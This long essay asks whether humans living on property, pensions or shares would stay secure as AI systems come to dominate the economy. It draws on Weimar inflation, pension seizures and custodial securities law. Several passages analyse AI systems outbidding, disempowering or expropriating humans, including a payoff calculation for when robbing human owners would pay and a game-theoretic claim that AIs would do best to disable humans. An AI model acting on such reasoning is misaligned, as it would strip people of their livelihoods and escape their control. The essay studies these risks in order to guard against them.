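Humans whose income keeps rising could still find it harder to buy food. Suppose a person's food costs $3,000 a year, of which $500 pays for land and energy and $2,500 for everything else. AI makes everything else 90% cheaper, so that part falls to $250. But AI systems also buy land for solar panels and data centers, and they bid up the price of land and energy twentyfold. That part rises to $10,000, which brings the total to $10,250. A person whose income has doubled from $4,000 to $8,000 can no longer afford the same food.

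Markets can produce this result without anyone wishing people harm. A landowner who can get ten times as much rent from a data center as from a farmer has a reason to choose the data center. Kulveit and colleagues add that if human customers make up only a small part of the market, firms may stop maintaining the supply chains people need. Some necessities could then disappear from sale.

How much land people can rent depends on how rich AI systems are and on what they want. Suppose total income is 10,000, and humans receive 500 of it and spend a fifth of that, 100, on land. The supply of land is fixed, and everyone rents it at the same price.

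| Part of AI income spent on land | AI spending on land | Human spending on land | Land that humans get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 100 | 51% |
| 5% | 475 | 100 | 17% |
| 50% | 4,750 | 100 | 2% |

Humans have 5% of the income in every row. They get half of the land if AI systems have little use for it, and almost none if AI systems value it highly. If humans were the only buyers before, they had all of the land then, even if their income was much smaller.

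In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Epoch AI expects land and energy to become the main constraints in the long run, because investment cannot create more of them. It concludes that human wages are then very likely to fall below what people need to live. The same scarcity would reduce what capital income can buy. This scarcity is not yet a dominant force, since Growiec and colleagues report that natural resources' share of income is small and has historically been fairly flat.

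The most direct way to keep people from being priced out would be for them to own the land and energy they need. A family that owns its farm can keep eating what it grows, and a higher land price makes the family richer if it sells. It would also help if more land and energy were left for people, for example because AI systems built much of their industry in space or needed less energy for each computation. Governments could also reserve farmland and electricity for people, whatever AI systems offered to pay.

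Korinek and Lockwood recommend taxing things whose supply is fixed, including land, radio spectrum and satellite orbits, because the tax does not reduce the supply. If people received the revenue from a tax on land rent, higher bids from AI systems would raise human incomes along with the price of land.

Davidson argues that keeping people alive would be cheap for such a rich economy. A co-author of Kulveit's feared that people without fortunes would have to compete with more productive beings that can multiply faster. Davidson suggested in reply that society could afford to support everyone now living and up to eight children per person, with stricter limits later. The expense is plausibly small relative to total output. But the true cost of using a field to support people is the value of whatever else it could produce, which rises as AI systems find more valuable uses for it, and someone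 must be willing to pay that cost.

That willingness could fade even if the cost stayed small. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, David Duvenaud, another of Kulveit's co-authors, imagined a society where the resources that support one person could run perhaps millions of virtual beings who seemed more sympathetic and morally superior. Using those resources to support a "legacy human" might come to seem irresponsible. Owning land would give people some legal protection if opinion shifted this way, while those living on government payments would have to keep convincing others that supporting them was justified.

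## Rentier households and the German inflation of 1914 to 1923

Before 1914, many middle-class Europeans were rentiers, who lived on income from property instead of wages. The ownership argument expects human owners to remain customers in the same way. In Germany, inflation destroyed most of what this income could buy in less than ten years, although nobody confiscated the property. Land gives a family some protection from rising prices, but a family that owns bonds depends on what the interest will buy.

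### Living on interest

The German census counted rentiers together with pensioners. *Die Verelendung des Mittelstandes* (Heiler, 1925), a study of how the German middle class became poor, gives their combined number as 810,458 in 1882 and 2,278,022 in 1907, when they were nearly 4% of the population. Part of the increase probably came from the public disability and old-age insurance that began in 1891, so true rentiers were a smaller group.

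*Wealth and its Distribution in Germany, 1895-2018* (Albers, Bartels and Schularick, 2022) shows that German households held most of their wealth in farms and in financial assets such as savings, bonds and shares. Safe investments paid little. Just before the war, German government bonds yielded about 4%, and British and French ones around 3.5%. At 4%, a household needed 45,000 marks to receive 1,800 marks a year, the minimum income the economist Gustav Schmoller set for the middle class. National income per head was 750 marks.

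The statistical handbook *Finanzen und Steuern im In- und Ausland* (1930) estimates that income from capital (dividends and interest) made up about 12% of German private income in 1913. Rents added about 2%. Many recipients also had a job or a business, so households that lived entirely on property received less than 14% of private income.

### How inflation canceled debts

The German state paid for the First World War largely by borrowing from its citizens, who bought about 98 billion marks of war bonds, roughly twice the national income of 1913. It kept running deficits after the war, and the central bank created money to cover them. Prices rose 2.4-fold during the war and another 30-fold between November 1918 and June 1922 (Brunnermeier, Correia and colleagues, 2024, *The Debt-Inflation Channel of the German (Hyper-)Inflation*). Hyperinflation followed, with prices rising by more than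 half every month, until one new mark replaced a trillion old ones in November 1923.

A loan contract fixes the number of marks that the borrower owes, whatever those marks will buy. *RGZ 107, 78* (1923), a ruling by the Reichsgericht, Germany's highest civil court, concerned a lender who had held a 13,000-mark mortgage since 1913 on land in the colony of German South-West Africa. In 1920, the landowner transferred 18,980 marks to cover the loan and overdue interest, and asked the lender to give up the mortgage. The cost of living had risen tenfold by then, so the payment was worth about 1,900 prewar marks. The lender refused it and called such repayments "pure mockery", because the landowner would keep the land and pay almost nothing for it.

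The table shows what the 13,000 marks alone would have bought at different dates.

| Date of repayment | Prices compared with prewar | Value in prewar marks |
|---|---|---|
| 1913 | 1 | 13,000 |
| Spring 1920 | about 10 | 1,300 |
| June 1922 | about 72 | 180 |
| November 1923 | about a trillion | far less than a pfennig |

Lenders who expect inflation can charge more interest. To earn 4% after inflation while prices rise 50% a year, a lender has to charge 56% (1.04 × 1.5 = 1.56). But many German loans ran for years at a fixed rate, and Brunnermeier and colleagues conclude from currency markets and contemporary accounts that people did not foresee the inflation at first. By 1922 it had wiped out the debts that existed when it began, so the old creditors had little left to lose in the hyperinflation.

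### What different owners kept

Albers and colleagues compare the value of several kinds of property in 1913 and 1927. By 1927 the currency was stable again and the law had restored part of the old debts.

| Property | Value left in 1927 |
|---|---|
| Savings, bonds and similar claims | 15% |
| Shares and other business equity | 43% |
| Houses and other real estate | 80% |
| Farmland | 115% |

These figures leave out what the owners owed. Suppose a house was worth 100,000 marks in 1913 and carried a mortgage of 60,000, leaving the owner with 40,000 in equity. By 1927, the house would have been worth 80,000, because rent controls and later a heavy tax on buildings pushed down house prices. The law eventually restored mortgages at 25% of their original value, so the owner would have owed 15,000. The owner's equity would have grown to 65,000, while the lender would have lost 45,000. An owner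 without a mortgage would have lost 20,000. The tax on buildings was meant to recover some of what owners had gained from the collapse of their debts.

The inflation therefore hurt some poorer households as well as the rich. Small farmers gained from higher land prices, while city tenants lost their modest savings. The share of wealth held by the richest 1% of Germans fell by 4.4 percentage points between 1913 and 1927, and Albers and colleagues attribute 2.4 points of this to inflation and changes in asset prices. A later version of the study, *Wealth and its Distribution in Germany, 1895–2021* (Albers, Bartels and Schularick, 2026), identifies the collapse in share prices after the war as one of the century's great equalizers.

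Shares in general performed very poorly amid political turmoil and a ruined currency, even though inflation was also wiping out what companies owed. Brunnermeier and colleagues examined about 700 German companies and found that those with the most debt saved the most on interest and hired more workers than the others. Shares in the most indebted companies also returned about 10% a year more than shares in companies with little debt, after adjusting for risk.

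Indebted companies also kept the interest they saved instead of paying higher dividends. A rentier who had swapped bonds for shares in 1914 would have ended up with more wealth, but might have had to sell shares at low prices to buy food in the meantime.

According to *Finanzen und Steuern im In- und Ausland*, income from capital in the territory Germany kept after the war fell from between 5.0 and 5.9 billion marks in 1913 to 1.4 billion in 1925. Its share of private incomes fell from about 12% to 2.6% and had recovered only to about 5% by 1929. Landlords' share roughly halved. If people spent in proportion to these incomes, those who lived on capital lost nearly four fifths of their influence over what firms produced. The figures can't show how much of this came from interest and how much from dividends.

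Workers' share of private incomes rose from just under 50% to 64% over the same period. Inflation explains only part of the increase. In Britain, which had no hyperinflation, the share rose from 49% in 1911 to 57% in 1924. The handbook attributes much of the change in both countries to the decline of farming and the growth of large firms.

Rentiers fared worse in France than in Britain. France stabilized the franc in 1928 at a fifth of its prewar gold value, so old government bonds still paid the same number of francs but had lost most of their worth. French savers had also lent heavily to Russia, where the Bolshevik government repudiated the debt in 1918. In Britain, prices more than doubled by 1920 but then fell. The government restored the pound's prewar gold value in 1925, and bondholders who kept their bonds recovered much of their loss.

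### The creditors' campaign

German creditors demanded that debtors repay old loans at least partly in money of the original value, a policy called revaluation. Most creditors belonged to the middle or lower middle class, according to *Private Equity, Social Inequity* (Hughes 1983). The debtors were businesses and other middle-class people, but most individuals owed nothing. Even so, Hughes estimates that only about 3% of voters felt vehemently about revaluation and another 10% strongly favored it.

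Two lower courts had sided with the landowner in the colonial mortgage case because, under the currency law, one mark was equal to any other. On November 28, 1923, the Reichsgericht overturned their decision, which gave creditors their breakthrough. It reasoned that the civil code's requirement of good faith took precedence, because legislators had never imagined such a collapse of the currency when they made paper money legal tender. The landowner had been compensated by the rise in the land's price in paper marks, and could fairly be asked to share it. The court set no general rate and told judges to weigh each case, including the debtor's finances, the kind of land, the taxes on it and any limits on rent.

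This threatened to produce an enormous number of lawsuits, and the government considered banning revaluation. In January 1924, the association of judges at the Reichsgericht warned in a letter that courts might not accept such a ban, though several of the judges apparently said later that they had disagreed with it. Critics pointed out that judges were often creditors themselves, and accused them of trying to gain power at parliament's expense. In February, an emergency decree restored 15% of the value of outstanding mortgages and treated those already repaid as settled.

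Creditors then turned to the 1924 elections. The conservative German National People's Party promised them much more, but it accepted a compromise after joining the government in early 1925. Reichstag records list a rival bill by several colleagues and Georg Best, a Darmstadt judge who had become the creditors' best-known advocate, but it failed. The laws of July 1925 restored the following parts of the original gold value.

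| Claim | Part restored |
|---|---|
| Mortgages | 25% |
| Company bonds | 15%, plus a claim on profits worth up to 10% for long-standing holders |
| Savings bank deposits | Usually 12.5% or more |
| Government bonds held since before July 1920 | 12.5%, which the state paid out by lottery over 30 years |
| Government bonds bought later | 2.5% |

The laws also reopened many mortgages that borrowers had repaid since June 1922. A lender with an outstanding prewar mortgage of 13,000 marks could now claim 3,250, compared with 1,950 under the decree of 1924. But the borrower did not have to repay the principal before 1932. Prices in the new currency were also about 40% higher than in 1913, so 3,250 marks would buy only what 2,300 had bought then.

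Political pressure probably helped creditors win the extra ten percentage points on mortgages, but they could not get much more. A party they founded won 1.6% of the vote in 1928. One bondholder sued the state, alleging that it had deliberately caused the inflation to escape its debts, and lost in every court.

People who had lent to the government recovered less than people who had lent to landowners. Hughes notes that in November 1923 the state was so obviously bankrupt that nobody seriously proposed revaluing its bonds, whereas a landowner still had land that could support a larger debt. The state also set by law how much it owed, so although rentiers had kept every legal right to their bonds, the value of those rights depended on a government that gained from reducing it.

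### Keynes and the slow route

Rentiers can also lose their income gradually and without inflation. The economist John Maynard Keynes hoped for this outcome in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936). He thought low interest rates and steady investment could make capital so plentiful, within a generation or two, that its owners would earn little beyond the cost of wear and a reward for risk and skill. People could still save for later, but they could no longer live on interest merely because capital was scarce. Keynes called this "the euthanasia of the rentier" and expected it to happen without a revolution.

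British investors had recently experienced a little of this. In 1932, the government persuaded most holders of its £2 billion war loan to accept 3.5% interest instead of 5%. Someone with £1,000 of the loan then received £35 a year instead of £50, though each pound bought more than in the 1920s because prices had fallen.

Keynes's prediction requires the return on capital to fall as capital accumulates, but it may not fall once machines can run without scarce workers. High returns can still hurt people who already own bonds. Suppose a bond pays $40 a year forever. If the market interest rate is 4%, the bond is worth $1,000. If automation raises the rate to 20%, buyers will pay only $200, because $200 invested elsewhere would also earn $40 a year. An owner who never sells still receives $40 a year, which buys as much as before if prices are stable. But if the economy grows by 20% a year, it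 will be 38 times larger after 20 years, and the bondholder's share of total income will have fallen by 97% even without inflation, default or theft.

### Money claims and shares in firms

A share entitles its owner to a fraction of whatever the company pays out, so it has no fixed amount for inflation to erode. In the example, a shareholder whose company grows with the economy would receive 38 times the original dividend. Shares are therefore a much better way for humans to keep up with a fast-growing economy. Shareholders still depend on the company to pay them, however, as the case of the German companies that kept their interest savings shows.

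Fixed claims have some advantages. If a company fails, its creditors get paid before its shareholders. If automation makes goods cheaper and governments let prices fall by 10% a year, a fixed income will buy almost three times as much after ten years. But most central banks now aim for about 2% inflation, and at that rate a fixed income loses a third of its purchasing power in 20 years.

What the German rentiers lost went mainly to other people, as with the British landowners. A similar inflation could reduce the human share of wealth if people had lent their savings to companies that no human owned, such as the company without members that Shawn Bayern describes. People could probably invest in such a company only by lending it money, and if inflation made the loan worthless, the company would still keep its machines.

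## Pensioners as people who live without wages

Hundreds of millions of people live mostly without wages because they have retired. The economist Robin Hanson thinks humans could live in much the same way among far more capable machines. In *Prefer Law to Values* (Hanson, 2009), he compares choosing such a future to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree needs cheap goods and a law that stops people from robbing him, but he doesn't need the locals to want his skills or share his values. Hanson expects humanity's "retirement income" to buy a comfortable life on the margins of the robots' economy if robots use the same law with humans as they use among themselves.

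Matthew Barnett made the same comparison in January 2025, in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. Ian Turner had asked what humans could offer AI systems that do almost everything better. Barnett answered that people could offer land, businesses and investments, and pointed to retirees, who live off "savings, government welfare, or investments."

The comparison with pensioners supports the ownership argument only to the extent that they live on savings and investments, which they own, rather than on welfare, which a parliament can change.

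### What pensioners live on

Most pensioners live mainly on public money. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, state pensions and other public transfers make up 56% of the income of people over 65, according to the OECD's *Incomes of older people*. Work provides 27%, capital (mostly personal pensions) about 10%, and occupational pensions, which come through employers, 7%. The figure for work includes the earnings of younger relatives who live with a pensioner. Public transfers make up 77% of the income that doesn't come from work.

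France relies heavily on taxes and payroll contributions, while the Netherlands relies much more on pension funds. The figures below are slightly older OECD data from *Surviving retirement* (Yanatma, 2025).

| Source of older people's income | France | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Public transfers | 78% | 43% |
| Occupational pensions | None | 40% |
| Capital and work | 22% | 17% |

A Dutch occupational pension is the better model for the ownership argument because it is a claim on a fund that owns shares, bonds and buildings. But most Dutch employees have to join their industry's fund and leave the investing to its board.

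People over 65 have 94% of the average income in France, which relies more on taxes to support pensioners, and 81% in the Netherlands, which relies more on pension funds. The French figure shows that people can remain good customers for decades on income that depends mainly on legislation. The comparison doesn't prove that taxes support pensioners better than funds do, because the two countries differ in many other ways.

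Hanson's retiree is in a weaker position than most pensioners because he moves abroad. An American who retires to Portugal usually can't vote for its parliament, has never paid Portuguese payroll taxes and may have no relatives there. He relies on strangers to respect his property, but he probably also receives Social Security, which American workers pay for. A fully automated economy would have no human workers to pay for such benefits.

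### Why workers go on paying

Supporting the old is becoming more expensive. OECD's *Rapidly ageing populations will continue to put pressure on pension systems* (2025) reports 33 people aged 65 or over for every 100 aged 20 to 64, up from 22 in 2000, and projects 52 by 2050. If everyone aged 20 to 64 worked and each older person received 40% of a worker's wage, workers would give up about 9% of their pay at the 2000 ratio, 13% at today's and 21% at the ratio projected for 2050.

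They accept this partly because old people vote. People over 65 are already a quarter of adults over 20 in the OECD and will be about a third by 2050. They also vote more reliably than young people. In the 2020 US election, turnout was 76% among citizens aged 65 to 74 and 51% among those aged 18 to 24.

If voting were limited to humans in an AI economy, people without wages would be nearly the whole electorate. But an election matters only if officials, police and whoever controls the machines act on the result. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast that Western states have treated people well for two or three centuries because the states needed them. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. He expects people who live on government payments to become something like full-time activists, each group campaigning for a bigger payment. Governments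 would then have a reason to take power away from the recipients.

Pensioners are a partial counterexample to the idea that states support people only when they need their work. Trammell and Ho point out in *Controlling the capital after AGI* (2026) that nearly every developed country makes large transfers to people whose labor has little market value, including the destitute, the disabled and the elderly. But these countries still need the work of pensioners' children, who also vote and would be angry if their parents went hungry.

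Workers also have a selfish reason to fund pensions. If the state cut them, many workers would have to support their own parents, whereas a tax spreads that cost among taxpayers. In Korea and Mexico, work provides around half of older people's household income, and some of that money may already come from their children. AI systems have no elderly parents, so they would lack this reason to support people. Developers could train them to care about humans, but then people's income would depend more on successful alignment than on property rights.

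Pensioners also feel entitled to their pensions because they paid for the previous generation's, but this feeling has less legal support than many people assume. Ephram Nestor paid into US Social Security for 19 years, then lost his benefits in 1956 when the government deported him for having belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s. The Supreme Court ruled in 1960 that he had no accrued property right to the benefits.

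Governments nonetheless have a practical reason to honor pensioners' past contributions, because workers who see pensioners cheated will resist paying in themselves. Humans could likewise appeal to their own past contributions, since people built AI systems and wrote the texts those systems learned from. That may be a good moral argument, but AI systems that need nothing more from humans could ignore it with little harm to themselves.

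Workers support pensions partly because they expect to grow old, and of their reasons, this one applies least to AI systems. Suppose a worker pays $8,000 a year from age 25 to 65, then receives $20,000 a year for 20 years. Ignoring interest, a 55-year-old who votes to abolish pensions saves $80,000 and loses $400,000. Even a 25-year-old saves $320,000 and loses $400,000. An AI system that paid for human pensions would save all its future payments by stopping and give up no pension, because it will never be an old human.

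Trammell and Ho describe another way for transfers to continue. Each rich citizen pays tax because the others' taxes fund courts that would force him to pay if he evaded it. They think this arrangement could in principle last indefinitely after human labor loses its value. When discussing a version that relies on voluntary gifts, they warn that a shock or a new bargain among the wealthy could end it.

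### Whether robbing one owner threatens the others

AI systems might have their own equivalent of old age, which is obsolescence. Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, proposes letting AI systems earn wages and own property so that they come to depend on the same law that protects human owners. (Guive Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers.)

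Guive Assadi asks why the rest of the United States doesn't seize the property of Alaskans, which is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to allow it and would easily win a war. His main answer is that all other owners would fear being next, and people who expect to be robbed stop working and investing. Between 1918 and 1921, the Bolsheviks took Russia's factories and requisitioned grain without paying for them. Assadi says in AXRP's podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026) that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so expropriation can't explain the whole collapse.

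In a related argument, Salib and Goldstein (2026) use game theory to claim that under today's law, humans and AI systems would each do best to disable the other, whatever the other side does, even though the conflict would badly harm both. They argue that AI systems would have a reason to avoid this conflict if they could make contracts, hold property and sue. According to Assadi, this proposal assumes that AI systems will still want to hire people. His own version is meant to work even if humans live entirely on income from assets they own.

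Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, objected that AI systems could take everything from owners who produce nothing, meaning humans, and leave every working AI system alone. Assadi replied that today's useful systems will one day be outdated too and live on their savings, so they would have the same reason to protect idle owners as a 55-year-old has to protect pensions. Even if the most advanced systems never expected to become obsolete, they might leave idle owners alone for fear that weaker systems would go on strike.

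Filan noted that the argument depends on AI progress continuing, so that older systems fall behind. It also fails if those systems can upgrade themselves, though Assadi asked why humans could not then be upgraded too. Assadi didn't want to rely heavily on the comparison with retirees, because people have special norms about old people.

A simple calculation gives an idea of how afraid AI systems would have to be. Suppose humans own a fraction h of all wealth and AI systems own the rest. If the AI systems take the human part and share it out, their combined wealth rises from 1 − h to 1. But the precedent creates a probability p that each system later loses everything in the same way. On average, the robbery pays if

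1 − p > 1 − h, which means p < h

If humans own half of all wealth, AI systems gain from robbing them unless the risk to themselves is at least 50%. A 5% risk is enough to deter the robbery if humans own only 5%, so humans with a small share would be safer in this respect because there is less to steal. The calculation leaves out the resources lost in fighting and any fall in production, which would also discourage an attack.

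The main question is whether robbing humans would put AI systems at any risk. Hanson writes in *Retiring Humans* that many of the about 70 retired people at a talk he gave thought only empathy stops others from killing retirees and taking their things. He thinks there are economic reasons too. A commenter replied that robots, unlike human societies, would have a clear characteristic to organize around.

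I think this is the strongest objection to Assadi. Slavery in the American South lasted for generations alongside fairly secure property for white people, who could see that the law would not treat them as it treated enslaved people. Assadi answers that most natural dividing lines between groups never lead to war, and that AI systems are more likely to unite against humans if the systems have no rights. He accepts that British settlers in Tasmania took everything from the native population, and thinks a similar outcome is more likely if a powerful and separate AI society meets humans suddenly. His argument doesn't apply if a single AI system dominates, or if AI systems can coordinate perfectly.

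Barnett argues more broadly that everyone is already at the mercy of the rest of society, yet the law protects most people well. Turner asked whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a law to keep humans out of their habitats. *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (Kulveit, 2026) criticizes economists for taking secure property for granted. Owning something often means that a state or company keeps a database record of it, and that record is worthless if the state stops enforcing it.

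AI systems could also push humans out without breaking any rule. Suppose a retired couple's land is worth $100,000 and the state taxes land at 1% a year. If demand from data centers raises its value twentyfold, the tax rises from $1,000 to $20,000, and the couple may have to sell. They would get $2 million, but every other plot would be expensive too. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* includes an analogy in which monkeys with index funds have to sell their forest and then go broke paying rent. The tax would not threaten an AI system that could easily afford it.

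Hanson is more hopeful. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he argues that modest savings and secure property rights could support many descendants, even if richer neighbors outbid them for sea views. At a 5% return, $10,000 grows to about $1.3 million in a century. That would support many descendants only if the price of necessities rises much more slowly than the savings.

Assadi's proposal also has a drawback for human customers. Because it protects human property by letting AI systems accumulate property of their own, the human share of capital could shrink even if nobody steals anything.

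### How three governments took over pension savings

Between 2008 and 2014, Argentina, Hungary and Poland took over much of the money in their compulsory private pension funds. All three had introduced these funds in the 1990s, partly so that workers would depend less on future taxpayers.

| | Argentina, 2008 | Hungary, 2010–11 | Poland, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | Roughly $25–30 billion | About $14 billion | About $50 billion |
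| Legal form | A law closed the private system | A law penalized people who stayed | A law moved 51.5% of the funds' assets |
| What members received | Credit toward a state pension | Credit toward a state pension, plus past returns above inflation | An equal credit with the state insurer |

Argentina's government announced its plan in October 2008, when the financial crisis had cut the value of the funds. The government said it was protecting savers from the markets, while critics said it needed the money. More than nine million people had accounts. The law promised them pensions at least as good as before, and allowed the companies that managed the funds some compensation in government bonds.

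Hungary let savers stay in private pension funds, but on much worse terms than if they moved to the state system. Those who wanted to stay had to say so by the end of January 2011, and would then earn no further state pension, even though their employers would still have to pay into the state system. About 97% of the roughly three million members moved to the state system. The government used their assets to reduce its debt and pay for current spending.

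The assets Poland took were mostly government bonds, which it canceled. This cut its official debt by about 9% of GDP, but the state now owed the savers future pensions instead. Unlike the bonds, these pension claims could not be sold, and parliament could more easily change their terms.

Courts did little to reverse the takeovers. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal upheld the transfer in 2015 because it considered the money in the funds public. The European Court of Human Rights declared a complaint about the Hungarian reform inadmissible in 2013. Argentina's Supreme Court sided in 2015 with a worker who had received nothing for extra voluntary contributions, but the private system stayed closed.

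These cases help test Assadi's argument, although he is mainly concerned with total expropriation. Argentine shares fell by about a tenth in a day when news of the plan broke. Other owners were right to worry, since in 2012 the government seized 51% of the oil company YPF from the Spanish firm Repsol, which later accepted about $5 billion in bonds as compensation. Yet fear of such consequences did not stop the pension takeover, and none of the three economies collapsed as Russia's had. Governments can apparently take one well-defined kind of property, offer a promise in return, and leave most other owners feeling safe enough to carry on.

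Compulsory accounts are especially easy for a government to take over because the state already has a list of them and the savers can't withdraw their money. Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that the state give everyone money from AI taxes, require them to invest it and let them spend only the returns, so that they no longer depend on fresh payments each year. A later government could take over those accounts just as these three did.

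### Losing savings without a wage to fall back on

Most people affected by these takeovers were still working. They lost control of money they had not planned to spend for years, but their pay continued as usual.

Duvenaud pointed out in reply to Davidson that a pensioner has no wages to fall back on and may starve. By contrast, a 40-year-old worker who loses $100,000 can replace it by saving $5,000 a year from wages until 60, even without interest.

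People who live only on capital are in trouble well before they lose all of it. Suppose a family has $1 million, earns 20% a year and spends $100,000 of the $200,000 it receives, so its wealth grows quickly. If the state or a fraudster takes 60% of that wealth, the remaining $400,000 brings in only $80,000 a year. If the family keeps spending $100,000 a year, it will run out of money in about nine years. If it halves its spending to $50,000, it can recover, but getting back to $1 million takes about nine years.

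A family already spending $200,000 a year would have to cut back by more than 60% before it could start to recover, and one that lost everything would have nothing to rebuild from. Pensioners in that position today can usually turn to their children or to a minimum benefit, and both depend largely on other people's wages. In a fully automated economy, either family would need help from other owners or from a government that could still tax the machines.

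## Shares held through custodians

Savers may have trouble collecting on their shares even if their government leaves private property alone. Most shareholders' shares are registered in the name of a financial firm, and the shareholders have only an entry in another firm's records. A custodian holds securities (shares, bonds and similar investments) for other people, often through further custodians. Holding shares this way is cheap and usually works, but it depends on every firm in the chain keeping accurate records, staying solvent and remaining legally free to pay.

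### From the register to the saver

Suppose a woman buys 100 shares of a listed US company through a broker. The company's register lists Cede & Co. instead of her. Cede & Co. is the registered owner on behalf of the Depository Trust Company (DTC), the central depository for US securities. DTC records the number of shares each of its members (mostly banks and brokers) holds. Only the broker's records show that 100 of the broker's shares are hers.

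| Link | What it has | Part in voting | Turn to receive the dividend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cede & Co. | Legal title | Passes its votes on to DTC's members | First |
| DTC | The benefit of Cede's shares, for its members | None of its own | Second |
| Broker | A claim on DTC | Votes as customers instruct | Third |
| Saver | A claim on the broker | Instructs the broker | Last |

The arrangement dates from a paperwork crisis on Wall Street, when brokers could not keep up with delivering paper certificates after each trade. The Delaware judge Laster (2017) recounts in *In re Dole Food Company, Inc. Stockholder Litigation* that Congress and the regulator had the certificates locked up in depositories. A trade now changes only the depositories' and brokers' records, and Cede remains the registered holder.

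A Delaware company has to recognize only its registered holders. The woman in Ohio can still sue the company's directors for some kinds of wrongdoing, but she can lose other rights through mistakes further up the chain. Laster cites two rulings that denied investors in the computer maker Dell the right to have a court set a fair price for their shares after a buyout. One group lost the right because the voting system was so complicated that they accidentally voted for the buyout. The other lost it because the nominee's name on the share certificates had changed.

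A saver who buys an index fund owns a piece of the fund, which owns the companies' shares through a custodian bank. The fund receives the dividends and deducts its costs before she gets anything. The fund's manager normally decides how to vote the shares, although some large managers now let investors choose among several voting policies. In a traditional pension fund, the trustees or the managers they hire vote the shares, and a member has only a claim to a pension. If a company's directors cheat its shareholders, the fund generally decides whether to sue them. The saver's own complaint would be against the people who run the fund.

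Britain is similar. The Digitisation Taskforce (2025), which advised the government on share ownership, reports that institutions own the vast majority of listed British shares by value and that their intermediaries usually exercise the shareholder rights. Many savers whose investments span the whole economy therefore have no vote in the companies they partly own.

### Security entitlements

Article 8 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that US states have adopted, calls the saver's claim on her broker a "security entitlement". The official commentary in the D.C. Code (1997) describes it as a package of rights against the broker and in the property the broker holds. She doesn't own any particular 100 shares. If her broker wrongly sells them, she generally can't get them back from the buyer unless the buyer helped with the wrongdoing.

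Customers' shares don't belong to the broker, so its ordinary creditors can't take them. If there are too few shares for everyone, customers divide what is left in proportion to their claims, regardless of who bought first. Article 8 treats each company's shares as a separate pool, but the bankruptcy rules for US brokers combine the pools. Suppose one customer has $100 of shares in company X, another has $100 in company Y, and a tenth of the X shares are missing. With separate pools, the first customer loses $10 and the second loses nothing, but under the bankruptcy rules each loses $5.

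When a broker fails without enough shares for everyone, some of its lenders have a claim to the shares ahead of its customers. The D.C. Code commentary gives the example of a broker, Able, that borrowed from two banks. Alpha Bank has a written agreement that certain shares are its security, but it left them in Able's account, so customers come before Alpha. Beta Bank had the shares securing its loan moved into its own account at the depository, which gave it "control". Beta therefore comes before the customers, even if Able had no right to pledge their shares, unless Beta colluded with Able. Lenders to a clearing corporation such as DTC come before its customers even without control.

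This seems harsh on savers who did nothing wrong. The commentary's defense is that the buyer or lender may be acting for savers too, such as the members of a pension fund, so taking the shares back would often just move the loss from one set of investors to another. Lenders would also have to investigate whether a broker was entitled to pledge each block of shares. US regulators try to prevent the problem instead. A broker may pledge customers' shares only with their consent and only to fund loans to customers, and it must keep enough unpledged shares to cover all the shares customers have fully paid for. If a broker breaks these rules and fails, the Securities Investor Protection Corporation, funded by its member firms, covers each customer's losses up to $500,000.

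A 2025 North Dakota bill would have repealed both exceptions for lenders. Testimony to the North Dakota Legislature (2025) warned that loans against shares would become more expensive for investors, and that a clearing corporation might refuse to keep the state's banks and brokers as members. Losing membership is the more serious danger for a small state, because a broker could hardly do business without access to the depository.

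### The English chain of trusts

English law reaches a similar result through a chain of trusts, described in *Intermediated securities* (2020) by the Law Commission, which advises the British government on legal reform. The firm at the top is the registered shareholder. It holds the shares in trust for the next firm, which holds its interest in trust for the one below, and so on down to the saver. Savers can generally make a claim only against the firm they deal with, and they can vote only if the firms above them agree to pass their votes on. Some corporate deals also need approval from a majority of shareholders by number, and a firm that holds shares for thousands of savers counts as only one shareholder.

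A trust keeps savers' shares away from a failed firm's creditors, but in Scotland this protection applies only if someone expressly created a trust for the saver. If some shares are missing, English savers would probably split the shortfall in proportion to their holdings. Regulations passed after the financial crisis require this for firms that go through a special insolvency procedure, but a court could decide differently in other cases.

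The Law Commission found several gaps higher up the chain. Each regulated firm compares its records with those of the next firm, but nobody checks the whole chain, and firms may do this on different days. If a distant firm loses the shares and then goes bankrupt, none of the others has to replace them. A custodian bank may also have the right to sell securities to recover what a failed firm owed it, even though the firm held them for its clients.

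Britain's compensation scheme paid at most £85,000 per person for each failed firm at the time of the study. The City of London Law Society called this limit "wholly inadequate" and wanted unlimited cover, paid for mainly by the industry. Roger Lawson, a private investor, replied that covering people's whole pensions would require a limit of many millions of pounds, which would be hard to fund.

### Lehman Brothers' European clients

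Lehman Brothers International (Europe), the American investment bank's main trading company in Europe, failed on September 15, 2008. Three weeks later, Steven Pearson, one of its administrators, told the High Court that they had not yet felt able to return anything to clients in the urgent cases they had examined (*Witness Statement of Steven Anthony Pearson*, 2008). He explained that Lehman itself held very little of what its clients wanted back. Most of it was with other banks, clearing systems and custodians, some of which were unwilling or unable to release it.

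Many clients also no longer owned the securities they had handed over. Hedge funds borrowed from Lehman, gave it securities as collateral, and often let it reuse them, for example by lending them to someone else. Suppose a fund borrowed $50 against $100 of shares and Lehman reused all of them. The fund would then have no shares to reclaim, and Lehman would owe it $50, the value of the shares minus the loan. If ordinary creditors recovered half of what Lehman owed them, the fund would get $25. Madigan reported in *Prime broker rage*, soon after the collapse, that $40 billion of hedge fund collateral had disappeared into Lehman and that the reused part looked almost impossible to recover.

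Lehman's records made the job harder. According to PwC's *Statement of Assumed Facts* (2009), Lehman sometimes had fewer securities than it was supposed to be holding for clients. It set aside cash to cover the gap but did not record which client's securities were missing, because it expected to find them soon. It last calculated how much cash to set aside on the morning of Friday, September 12, using figures from the night before, so the amount did not reflect Friday's trading. Lehman failed on Monday. More than half of the $1.9 billion in its main accounts for clients' cash was at a German bank in the same group, which the German regulator froze the day Lehman failed.

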